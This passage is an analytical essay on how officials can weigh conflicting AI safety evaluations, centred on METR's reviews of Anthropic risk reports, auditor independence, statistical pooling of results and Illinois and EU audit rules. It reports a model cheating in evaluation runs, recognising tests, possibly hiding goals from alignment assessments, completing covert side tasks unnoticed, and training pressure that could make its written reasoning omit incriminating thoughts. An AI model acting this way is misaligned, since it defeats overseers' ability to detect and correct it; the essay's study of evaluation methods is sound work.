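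The disagreement was sharper in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also agreed that Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the model's behaviour, had found no evidence of dangerous goals. But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.

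The two organisations therefore agreed on the result but disagreed about how sensitive the test was. As with the sandbagging tests, a clean result is weaker evidence if the assessment would miss most of the models it is meant to catch, and the result alone cannot show how many it would miss.

METR doubted the assessment's sensitivity for two main reasons. The model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests. It had also misbehaved in minor ways that the assessment missed. For instance, while measuring the model's time horizon, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Because the assessment missed known misbehaviour, it may also have missed other problems.

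This doubt affected Anthropic's reasoning about three of the eight routes to catastrophe it had considered, because that reasoning relied on the alignment assessment. The three were subtle underperformance on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions in governments. METR only "mostly" agreed that each contributed little risk. A single weak test could undermine all three conclusions, so they were not independent reassurances.

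One of Anthropic's tests measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic privately told METR that the test had flaws and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to evade notice, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

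### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

In May 2026 METR reviewed another of Anthropic's arguments about Opus 4.6, this one on whether the model could automate research and development. Anthropic feared that a model able to do this might produce dangerous advances too quickly for people to control. It argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low because Opus 4.6 could not do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

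The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with this evidence:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1%.
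- The table containing the question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged reassuring answers.
- Five people had at first given more worrying answers. Three said such a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, but not the people who had given reassuring answers.
- One of the five never directly answered that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic nevertheless counted this person among those who thought the model fell short.

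METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the procedure would have been one-sided. Some employees may have misread the question and given answers that were too worrying or too reassuring, but Anthropic's follow-up could correct only the ones that were too worrying. METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, because the programmers in its 2025 trial had believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

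METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had done so.

METR's criticism removed a reason for believing that the model could not automate research but gave no reason to believe that it could (it was an undercutting defeater, not a rebutting one). A calculation with invented numbers shows how both organisations could reach the same conclusion while giving the survey different weight. Suppose two readers start with a 10% estimate of the chance that the model can automate research. The first thinks the survey result is 20 times as likely if the model can't do this as if it can, so the survey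 alone lowers her estimate to about 0.6%. The second is more sceptical of the survey and thinks the result only 1.5 times as likely, so her estimate falls to about 7%. If she then learns of tests and public experience that are together 20 times as likely if the model can't automate research as if it can, her estimate falls to about 0.4%.

Such a review is easy to misreport. A headline saying that METR found the evidence inadequate would suggest that it considered the model dangerous, and one saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would suggest that it approved of the argument. METR avoids both errors in the review's summary table by rating the reasoning behind each claim separately from its own agreement with the claim.

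The dates also matter because much of the evidence that persuaded METR in May did not exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. Months of public use without a catastrophe are good evidence that a model was safe to release, but a company can collect this evidence only by releasing the model. METR had relied on similar evidence in March, when it said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use. Anthropic also gave METR some further information in private, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR found it helpful but not sufficient. So the conclusion may have been true in February even though the case published then was too weak.

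METR also questioned a step in Anthropic's reasoning that a better survey could not have fixed. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that progress could still accelerate enormously if AI carried out all the experiments and people only chose the direction. It therefore marked itself "uncertain" about whether the lack of full automation was enough to make the risk low.

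### How the reviews worked

For the 2025 report, METR received drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions, and a parallel review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR asked questions in a shared chat channel and gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless.

One answer on the checklist turned out to be wrong. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because a model under such pressure may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. METR could not have found the error by rereading the draft, because Anthropic had not known about it when writing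 the draft.

METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It interviewed only one, who did not substantially contradict the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models. The procedure depended on good faith and would not have stopped a developer that set out to deceive its reviewer.

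Both sides revised their documents. METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues in an earlier version, and nine minor and three significant issues in the final one. In 2026 METR began publishing reviews of both the original draft and the revised one. After Anthropic revised its February draft on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) removed two significant issues and six minor ones. In May METR removed its complaint about the miscounted survey answer because it expected Anthropic to correct the figure.

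Publishing both versions of the review helps outsiders, because readers who saw only the final one couldn't tell a report with many corrected faults from one that had few to begin with. The earlier review also shows which criticisms the developer accepted, and an official can use those concessions without judging the technical arguments herself.

Private answers are less useful to readers. METR dropped some objections after Anthropic responded to them in correspondence that neither organisation published. In one case, Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR, but they cannot assess it themselves.

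### Later reviews and a disputed threshold

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed two parts of it that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

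The review of automated research was far more extensive. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic had set an early warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

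In May METR had only weakened Anthropic's argument. In November it had evidence against one of the company's claims, though not enough to call it false. METR estimated that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. This resembles a possibility METR raised in May, that AI might greatly accelerate research without fully automating it.

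A range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side of a threshold of 2, so careful people could read the same figures differently. They could also disagree about whether to count the whole speed-up or only the part caused by AI, which METR's best guess put at about 80%. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, just short of doubling. Someone who counted the whole speed-up would say that Anthropic had reached the threshold. The estimate is also for October, while Anthropic's claim was about models from July, when AI was probably contributing less. Not everyone at METR used the same wording either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, from her reading of the findings and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

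Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence that METR found convincing, and that METR admits readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. An official therefore can't weigh the experts' arguments, one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, and has to judge METR by its competence, record and interests.

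### Whether METR is independent enough

METR does not accept payment for its reviews, but its *Featured Research* discloses that AI companies, including Anthropic, have given it model access and free tokens. Access can influence a reviewer as money does, because a reviewer who needs it for future work has a reason not to offend the company that grants it.

Until late 2026, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews. It never did, and it redacted very little. In the March review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained its models. Even an unused veto might affect what a reader should conclude. Suppose a reviewer endorses 90% of sound safety arguments and 30% of unsound ones. An endorsement is then three times as likely for a sound argument as for an unsound one. The veto alone does not change this ratio, because no developer would block an endorsement.

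It can do harm in other ways. Suppose the developer secretly commissions three such reviews and publishes only a favourable one. If the reviewers err independently, the chance of having a favourable review to publish is 99.9% for a sound argument and 66% for an unsound one, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. The ratio also falls if the reviewer becomes more lenient for fear of a veto. If it then endorses 95% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, the ratio is about 1.6.

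Anthropic agreed to let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which reduced these dangers because people would have noticed if no review had appeared. With the original rates, a blocked review would have been seven times as likely for an unsound argument as for a sound one, so Anthropic had a reason to publish criticism instead of suppressing it. The term could not prevent METR from softening a criticism in advance.

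Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to Anthropic, and no authority that the company couldn't withdraw. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. He thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

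A month later, Anthropic changed the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate and announces that a METR team will have access like that of employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools, and that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators in the lowest of three tiers, including SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

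The new terms answer the objection about the veto but not the others. Six people are a small team for a company of Anthropic's size, and Anthropic granted the access voluntarily. Working in the company's offices may also strengthen the personal ties that worry Gyges. Anthropic also largely controls who reviews it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of its board, can request an outside review, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

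However, a reviewer with no ties and no access may find very little. Suppose a close reviewer notices 80% of serious faults and a distant one notices 40%. The distant reviewer would report more only if the close one withheld more than half of what it found. METR does not seem to have been that lenient, since it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and disputed the company's claim about the threshold in November. But it agreed in all four of its main reviews that the risk was low. Anthropic may have been right each time, but METR has not yet publicly rejected the central conclusion of one of these reports, so its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from a reviewer known to have done so.

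Independence also depends on a reviewer's evidence as well as their interests. An honest reviewer who works from the developer's data will repeat any error in them. Anthropic's internal team and METR both endorsed the 2025 report, but they relied heavily on the company's own experiments, so their endorsements were weaker evidence than two separate investigations would have been. METR's agreement in May was more independent in this respect because METR relied on its own tests and on public experience with the model.

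Readers can allow for such things only if reviewers disclose them. Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that evaluators should attach an "audit card" to their results, stating who they are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed their work. They found that most existing evaluation reports left out important parts of this information. METR's reviews disclose much of it, and the entries on access and publication show how the terms changed:

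| Review | Private material | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal review, checklist answers, one interview | Review for confidential information; no changes |
| METR, March 2026 | Unredacted drafts, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto; one point reworded |
| METR, May 2026 | Survey questions, internal review, results of internal monitoring | Redaction and veto; neither used |
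| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Redaction and veto; neither used |
| METR, November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose |

The November review drew on far more private evidence than the others, and Anthropic withheld much of that evidence from the public. Deeper access probably made METR's judgement more accurate, but readers were less able to check that judgement and had to rely more on METR's independence.

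## Combining results that still conflict, and deciding what to do

The official may know how each evaluator ran its test, what it counted as a success and who reviewed the work, and still be unable to reconcile the two results or discard either one. If she wants to combine them into a single figure, the method depends on whether the evaluators measured a quantity or gave a probability.

### Averaging two measurements

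Suppose A measures a model's time horizon as 10 hours and B measures it as 16, each with a standard error of 1 hour. The usual method weights each result by one over its squared standard error, so that more precise results count for more. Here the weights are equal, so the average is 13 hours, with a standard error of 1/√2, or about 0.7 hours. That is much too small, because the difference between two such results has a standard error of only 1.4 hours, and chance would almost never put them 6 hours apart. Unless A and B measured different things, at least one of their standard errors leaves out a source of error.

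In 1932 the physicist Raymond Birge suggested multiplying all the stated errors by a common factor. The usual choice is the Birge ratio:

*Birge ratio = √(χ²/(n − 1))*

Here n is the number of results. Dividing each result's distance from the average by its stated error, squaring the answers and adding them up gives χ². A and B are each three standard errors from 13, so χ² is 9 + 9 = 18 and the ratio is √18, or about 4.2. Multiplying the error of 0.7 by this ratio widens it to 3.0. According to *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024), the Particle Data Group and CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, both use the ratio routinely, although the method lacks statistical foundations.

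A random-effects model, which is common in medical research, adds an error instead of multiplying one:

*result = true value + effect of the test + random error*

The effect of the test is whatever shifts all of an evaluator's runs together, such as its harness or its choice of tasks. In the model, these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ. Measurement specialists call τ dark uncertainty, because it becomes visible only when people compare results. Two results 6 apart imply a variance of 6²/2 = 18 for each. The stated error accounts for 1 of this, so τ² is 17 and τ is about 4.1. The average of the two results then has a standard error of √(18/2), which is again 3.0.

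The two methods match only because A and B stated equal errors. If B's error is 2, the answers separate:

| Stated results | Ordinary average | With the Birge ratio | With random effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ± 1 and 16 ± 1 | 13 ± 0.7 | 13 ± 3.0 | 13 ± 3.0 |
| 10 ± 1 and 16 ± 2 | 11.2 ± 0.9 | 11.2 ± 2.4 | 12.8 ± 3.0 |

Birge's method assumes that everyone understated their errors by the same factor, so A keeps four times B's weight. The random-effects model assumes that every test has its own unknown effect of roughly the same size. These effects are much larger than the difference in precision, so A and B get almost equal weight. The second assumption suits AI evaluations better, because running the model more often shrinks the random error but doesn't remove the shift that a poor harness causes in every run. The random-effects model is also safer when nobody knows which assumption holds.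 In the simulations in *Bayesian model selection* (2021), it still estimated the average well when the data followed Birge's assumption, while Birge's method became unreliable when the data followed the random-effects assumption.

Neither method works well with only two results. The widened error of 3.0 is a rough estimate, and a standard 95% interval calculated from only the values 10 and 16 runs from −25 to 51 hours. A Bayesian version of Birge's method accounts for the uncertainty in the widened error by multiplying it again, by √((n − 1)/(n − 3)). This increases the error by 7% when there are 16 results and 73% when there are four, but it cannot be used with three or fewer.

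Errors that the evaluators share also stay hidden. If A and B had both used tasks that the model had seen in training, both results would be too high, and the difference between them would not reveal the error. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), which compares ways of measuring parts of semiconductor chips, treats its estimate of dark uncertainty as a lower bound for this reason. *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸* (2025) notes that such methods also assume the extra variability affects every measurement equally.

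Physicists face this problem with G, the constant that sets the strength of gravity. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, combined 16 measurements that scattered about four times as widely as their typical stated error. In units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², a version of Birge's method gave 6.67429 ± 0.00013, and random effects gave 6.67399 ± 0.00025. Merkatas and colleagues object that both methods widen the errors of results near the consensus as readily as those of results far from it. Their own model, which can assign more dark uncertainty to the outlying results, gave 6.67408 ± 0.00024. Treating outliers this way is reasonable if the central results are independent of one another, but if they agree because they share a fault, the model will add more uncertainty to the wrong experiments.

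### When an average misleads

An average is meaningless if the evaluators measured different things. METR's two estimates for GPT-5.4, with and without the runs that exploited shortcuts, average 9.5 hours, which isn't an estimate of either quantity. Averaging is also wrong if someone has shown that one test was faulty. If B's environment had contained the answers to its tasks, the best estimate would be A's 10 ± 1, and including B's 16 would make it worse.

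The official might instead know that one test was faulty but not which one. The true value is then close to 10 or close to 16, and 13 is one of the least likely values between them. She can represent this with a mixture distribution that gives each test an even chance of being the sound one. The mixture gives a 2% chance that the true value is between 12 and 14 hours, compared with 26% for a single bell curve of 13 ± 3.

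A mixture also lets us use later evidence to identify the sound test. Merkatas and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, one six-sided and one twelve-sided. Someone picks a die, with the six-sided one twice as likely to be picked, and rolls a four. This raises the chance that it was the six-sided die from 67% to 80%. Similarly, a sound third measurement of 11 ± 1 would favour A over B by about 400 to 1. Averaging all three results would give 12.3, which is not close to any of them.

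### Combining probabilities

Evaluators often give a probability instead of a measurement. Suppose A puts the chance that the model has the capability at 90%, and B puts it at 50%. These are odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | (0.9 + 0.5)/2 | 70% |
| Geometric average of odds | √(9 × 1) = 3 | 75% |
| Multiplying odds | 9 × 1 = 9 | 90% |

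The linear average, another mixture, is appropriate when the official thinks that one evaluator has understood the evidence and the other hasn't, but she can't tell which. Its drawback is that the result depends on whether she averages the opinions before or after updating on new evidence. If new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, updating both opinions and then averaging them gives 94.4%, but averaging first and then updating gives 95.5%. The two results agree if she also shifts weight to the evaluator whose opinion made the new evidence more probable.

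With a geometric average, the order makes no difference. This rule suits two people who have judged the same evidence, because their agreement adds no new evidence (90% and 90% still give 90%). But it gives extreme opinions a lot of weight. If A raised its figure from 90% to 99.9%, the geometric average would rise from 75% to 97%, and the linear average only from 70% to 75%. An evaluator that exaggerates its confidence can dominate the result.

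Multiplying odds is appropriate when the evaluators have separate evidence and both started from 50%. If they agree, the combined confidence is higher than either evaluator's own. Two evaluators at 90% give combined odds of 81 to 1, or 99%. If A is at 90% and the other evaluator is at 80%, the result is 97%. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran and his co-authors, who defend a rule of this kind, call this effect synergy. An evaluator at 50% doesn't change the result, because its investigation hasn't moved it in either direction.

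If the evaluators started from some other prior, multiplying their odds counts it twice, so the official has to divide by the prior odds once:

*combined odds = A's odds × B's odds / prior odds*

With a prior of 20%, opinions of 90% and 50% combine to odds of 36 to 1, or 97%. B's 50% now supports the capability, because B's investigation raised the figure from 20%. The formula also reproduces the earlier result that A's and B's opposite reports cancel and leave 20%. Taken separately, those reports imply 69% and 3%, and a linear average would give 36%. Because the combined figure depends on the prior, the official should ask each evaluator what it believed before its test, and only then combine their opinions.

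### The probability at which to hold back

Often the official doesn't need an exact probability, because she only has to decide whether to release the model or hold it back. Suppose releasing a dangerous model costs 20, and delaying a harmless one costs 1. If the probability of danger is p, releasing costs 20p on average and holding back costs 1 − p. She should hold back if 20p is greater than 1 − p, which means:

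*p > 1/(1 + 20), or about 4.8%*

In general, the threshold is the loss from a needless delay divided by the sum of both losses. At a probability of 20%, the expected loss is 4 from releasing the model and 0.8 from holding it back, so she should hold it back. Evaluator B's report alone would have justified a release, but Evaluator A's report offsets B's.

It is hard to estimate how bad each mistake would be, but the official can avoid most of the difficulty by working out how much worse one must be than the other to change the decision. If the probability of danger is 20%, holding back is better whenever a missed danger is more than four times as bad as a needless delay. People who disagree about whether it is 10 or 1,000 times as bad should therefore still agree to hold back.

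The choice of pooling rule may not matter either. If the evaluators' opinions are 90% and 50%, she would hold back under all the rules above. If they are 10% and 1%, the linear average is 5.5%, just above the threshold, but the geometric average is 3.2%, just below it. She would then have to find out whether the evaluators had judged the same evidence.

### What another test is worth

Before deciding, the official could pay for a third test. Suppose evaluator C errs independently of A and B and correctly identifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 models with a 20% probability of danger, 200 are dangerous, and C would catch 180 and miss 20. C would clear 720 of the 800 harmless models and wrongly flag the other 80. Of the 740 models C clears, 20 are dangerous, or 2.7%, so the official could release a model that C clears.

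Without C, she would hold back all 1,000 models and cause 800 needless delays. Counting each needless delay as a loss of 1, that is an average loss of 0.8 per model. With C, she would cause 80 needless delays and miss 20 dangerous models, each a loss of 20, for a total of 480, or 0.48 per model. Testing a model is therefore worth up to 0.32 of a needless delay. All of this value comes from negative results, because she would hold the model back after a positive one anyway.

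A somewhat less accurate test would be worth nothing to her, because a single result can change her decision only if the test's accuracy exceeds 83%. If C were right only 80% of the time, its negative report would leave a probability of 5.9%, and she would still hold back. A test that raises false alarms about only 2% of the harmless models but misses half of the dangerous ones would give strong evidence when positive, but its negative report would lower the probability only to 11%. She would need three independent negative reports from such tests to bring the probability below the threshold.

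C's test is also worth less if it depends on A's report or is slow. If C copied A's positive report half the time, the test would be worth 0.16. If C worked independently but took a quarter as long as the delay would have lasted, each release after a negative result would save only three-quarters of a needless delay, and the value would fall to 0.14.

### Split juries and divided courts

Courts regularly have to act on divided opinions. In *Law and the Epistemology of Disagreements* (2018), the legal scholar Alex Stein argues that American courts count votes and ignore what the disagreement reveals about how reliable a decision is.

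In one of Stein's examples, twelve jurors all vote to convict a man of robbing a bank. Six believe a passer-by who identified him and distrust the bank's cashier, and the other six do the opposite. The verdict counts as unanimous because jurors only have to agree on guilt. If ten jurors believed the passer-by and two believed neither witness, the judge would have to declare a mistrial. Stein considers the second case stronger than the first, because in the first each half of the jury rejects the other half's reason for convicting.

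Safety reviews can hide the same disagreement. Suppose a model will cause harm only if it has both the skill and the inclination, and that these are independent. One reviewer puts the chance of the skill at 5% and the chance of the inclination at 60%. The other reverses the figures. Both calculate a risk of 3%, below the threshold of 4.8%, and seem to agree that release is acceptable. But averaging their estimates for each factor before multiplying gives 32.5% for both factors, and so a risk of about 11%. An official who saw only the two final figures wouldn't know that the reviewers disagreed, but she would if their reviews rated each step separately from the conclusion, as METR's do.

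Stein also criticises narrow decisions on appeal. An American appeals court can uphold a conviction despite a violation of the defendant's rights if two of its three judges find the error "harmless beyond a reasonable doubt". He argues that the third judge's dissent is itself a reasonable doubt. Probability supports his argument, because a 2–1 majority of equally reliable, independent judges is no more likely to be right than a single judge. The same is true of evaluators. Stein accepts 5–4 Supreme Court rulings on what a law means, because the Court must give the law some meaning, but he thinks lower courts should defer to them less and the Court should be more willing to reconsider them. A regulator could similarly act on a divided assessment but set an early date for review.

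Stein advises someone who disagrees with a peer to ask how much harm each of them would do if mistaken, and to choose the less harmful error. He leaves out probabilities because the disagreement is partly about who is more likely to be wrong. Following this rule would make the official too cautious. If a missed danger were only twice as bad as a needless delay, she would hold the model back however unlikely the danger was. Yet if the probability of danger were 20%, and a needless delay counted as one unit of harm, holding back would cause 0.8 units on average and releasing only 0.4. She can estimate the probability from the evaluators' records because she is not a party to the disagreement.

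He also rejects Elga's equal weight view, using the example of two surgeons with similar training who disagree about how to operate. He takes the view to mean that each surgeon should use the other's method on every second patient, so half the patients would get the wrong treatment. He would let each surgeon follow their own judgement, since patients could soon tell from the results which surgeon to choose. But Elga's view is about how confident the surgeons should be, and it doesn't require them to alternate methods. Alternating would also reveal the better method, perhaps more clearly, because each surgeon would have tried both.

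### Precautionary classifications

AI developers make such decisions when they classify their models. OpenAI has sometimes rated a model "High" as a precaution, without proof that it had reached that level. In August 2026, while still assessing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the next level up.

Such a classification makes sense if the probability is above the threshold for acting, even when it is well below 50%, so outsiders should not read it as a finding that the model has the capability. If a company gave the "High" rating to every model with a 20% chance of deserving it, four out of five of those models would lack the capability, and the rating would still have been the right decision each time. A company's statement that it cannot rule something out is less informative, because nobody can reduce a probability to zero. It would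 be more informative if the company said what probability it would treat as low enough, which would be 4.8% with the figures used above.

A precautionary rating usually leads to safeguards instead of a complete halt, which makes the conflict between evaluators less important. Suppose safeguards add a loss of 0.2 whether or not the model is dangerous, and reduce the loss from a dangerous model from 20 to 2. If the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the expected loss is 0.6 for releasing it with safeguards, 0.8 for holding it back, and 4 for releasing it without safeguards. Safeguards are the best choice at any probability between about 1% and 27%, so evaluators who estimated 3% and 20% could agree to use them, provided they also agreed that the safeguards worked.

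### Publishing every figure or agreeing on a retest

An evaluator can also publish all the conflicting figures, as ARC Prize does with its two scores for Astra and METR did with its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can then apply their own thresholds and use the figure that fits their question. But some will choose a figure because it favors their conclusion, as the misleading comparisons of Astra with older models showed, and publishing them all doesn't settle whether to release the model. For conflicting measurements of G, CODATA recommends a value with a widened error, and the separate results remain available to anyone who wants to combine them differently.

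A joint retest can settle more of the disagreement if A and B agree beforehand on the claim, the model version, the harness, the budget and the treatment of cheating. They should also agree on which results would count for each side. Suppose A believes the model succeeds in half of its attempts and B believes it succeeds in a tenth. They could run 20 attempts and accept A's view if at least six succeed, and B's otherwise. If A is right, this rule will wrongly favour B about 2% of the time, and if B is right, it will wrongly favour A about 1% of the time. Neither side can then reject the test because of its outcome, though a flaw in the shared harness would mislead them both.

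The Frontier Model Forum recommends replication especially for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It warns that replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. A failed replication may therefore reflect only a difference in setup.

Even a careful replication may not end a conflict. Physicists at NIST, the American standards institute, spent ten years on a new measurement of G, the gravitational constant, and kept the result hidden in a sealed envelope until the end. Scientific American reports that they repeated the methods of a 2014 study by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures and hoped for the same result. They used the bureau's own apparatus, with some modifications. But *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance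 at NIST* reports a value that is lower than the bureau's by far more than the stated errors can explain. The replication did narrow the possible causes of the conflict. A difference between designs cannot explain the gap, so the cause must lie in the modifications or in an error that affected only one of the measurements.

### Whose finding prevails, and who picks the auditor

If A and B still disagree after all this, the law might specify whose finding counts. Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

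The Act has no rule for conflicting assessments. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act, including by following its own safety framework, and whether its internal controls are adequate. An auditor could therefore approve a company even if A considers its model dangerous and B considers it safe. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to securities law, because the Act leaves the public to judge from what companies disclose and does not empower Illinois to decide which models are good or bad.

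Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that publicly relied on the more reassuring of two assessments might use this defence, but it would be weaker if the developer knew of the other assessment and did not disclose it.

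The European Union's code for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that developers can sign. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its safety and security chapter. A sentence quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* requires evaluations by qualified independent outsiders "in addition to internal model evaluations", without ranking the two. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions, neither of which concerns conflicting results. One is for models already shown to be comparably safe, and the other is for developers that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

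Without a rule for which result prevails, the developer usually makes the first decision. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, says that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes but do not replace them. A legislature could instead let the most worrying result prevail until someone refutes it. This would suit tests that miss many dangers and rarely raise false alarms, but a false alarm becomes more likely with each added evaluator. If ten independent evaluators each have a false-positive rate of 10%, there is a 65% chance that at least one will report a danger in a harmless model.

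In Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor. The Act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payments that depend on the audit's results. It requires the auditor to be competent and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. But AI evaluators have few common standards, so two qualified auditors could follow the Act and still reach different conclusions. The Act does not require developers to change auditors, so a firm that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, even though its fee can't depend on the results. The EU code also makes the developer responsible for securing evaluators, which in practice lets the developer make much of the choice.

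Approval can be almost worthless as evidence when a company chooses a lenient auditor. Suppose a strict auditor approves 90% of companies that comply and 30% of those that don't, while a lenient one approves 95% of those that comply and 80% of those that don't. If a company was equally likely to comply or not, the strict auditor's approval raises the probability of compliance from 50% to 75%, and the lenient one's raises it only to 54%. Readers who know each auditor's record can allow for this, and a company that complies would then have a reason to hire the strict one.

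Illinois helps readers build such records. The audit report must name the staff involved and describe their methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, so an unfavourable audit would be hard to hide. However, nothing in the Act expressly prevents a company from sounding out several firms before it hires one.

Before the EU completed its code, the European think tank interface recommended that the EU's AI Office accredit and oversee evaluators. It would have exempted a developer only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. Accreditation could exclude incompetent auditors, but developers could still choose the most lenient accredited firm. A regulator could prevent that by assigning auditors itself, but with so few qualified organisations, it would soon be sending the same auditors back to the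 same companies.
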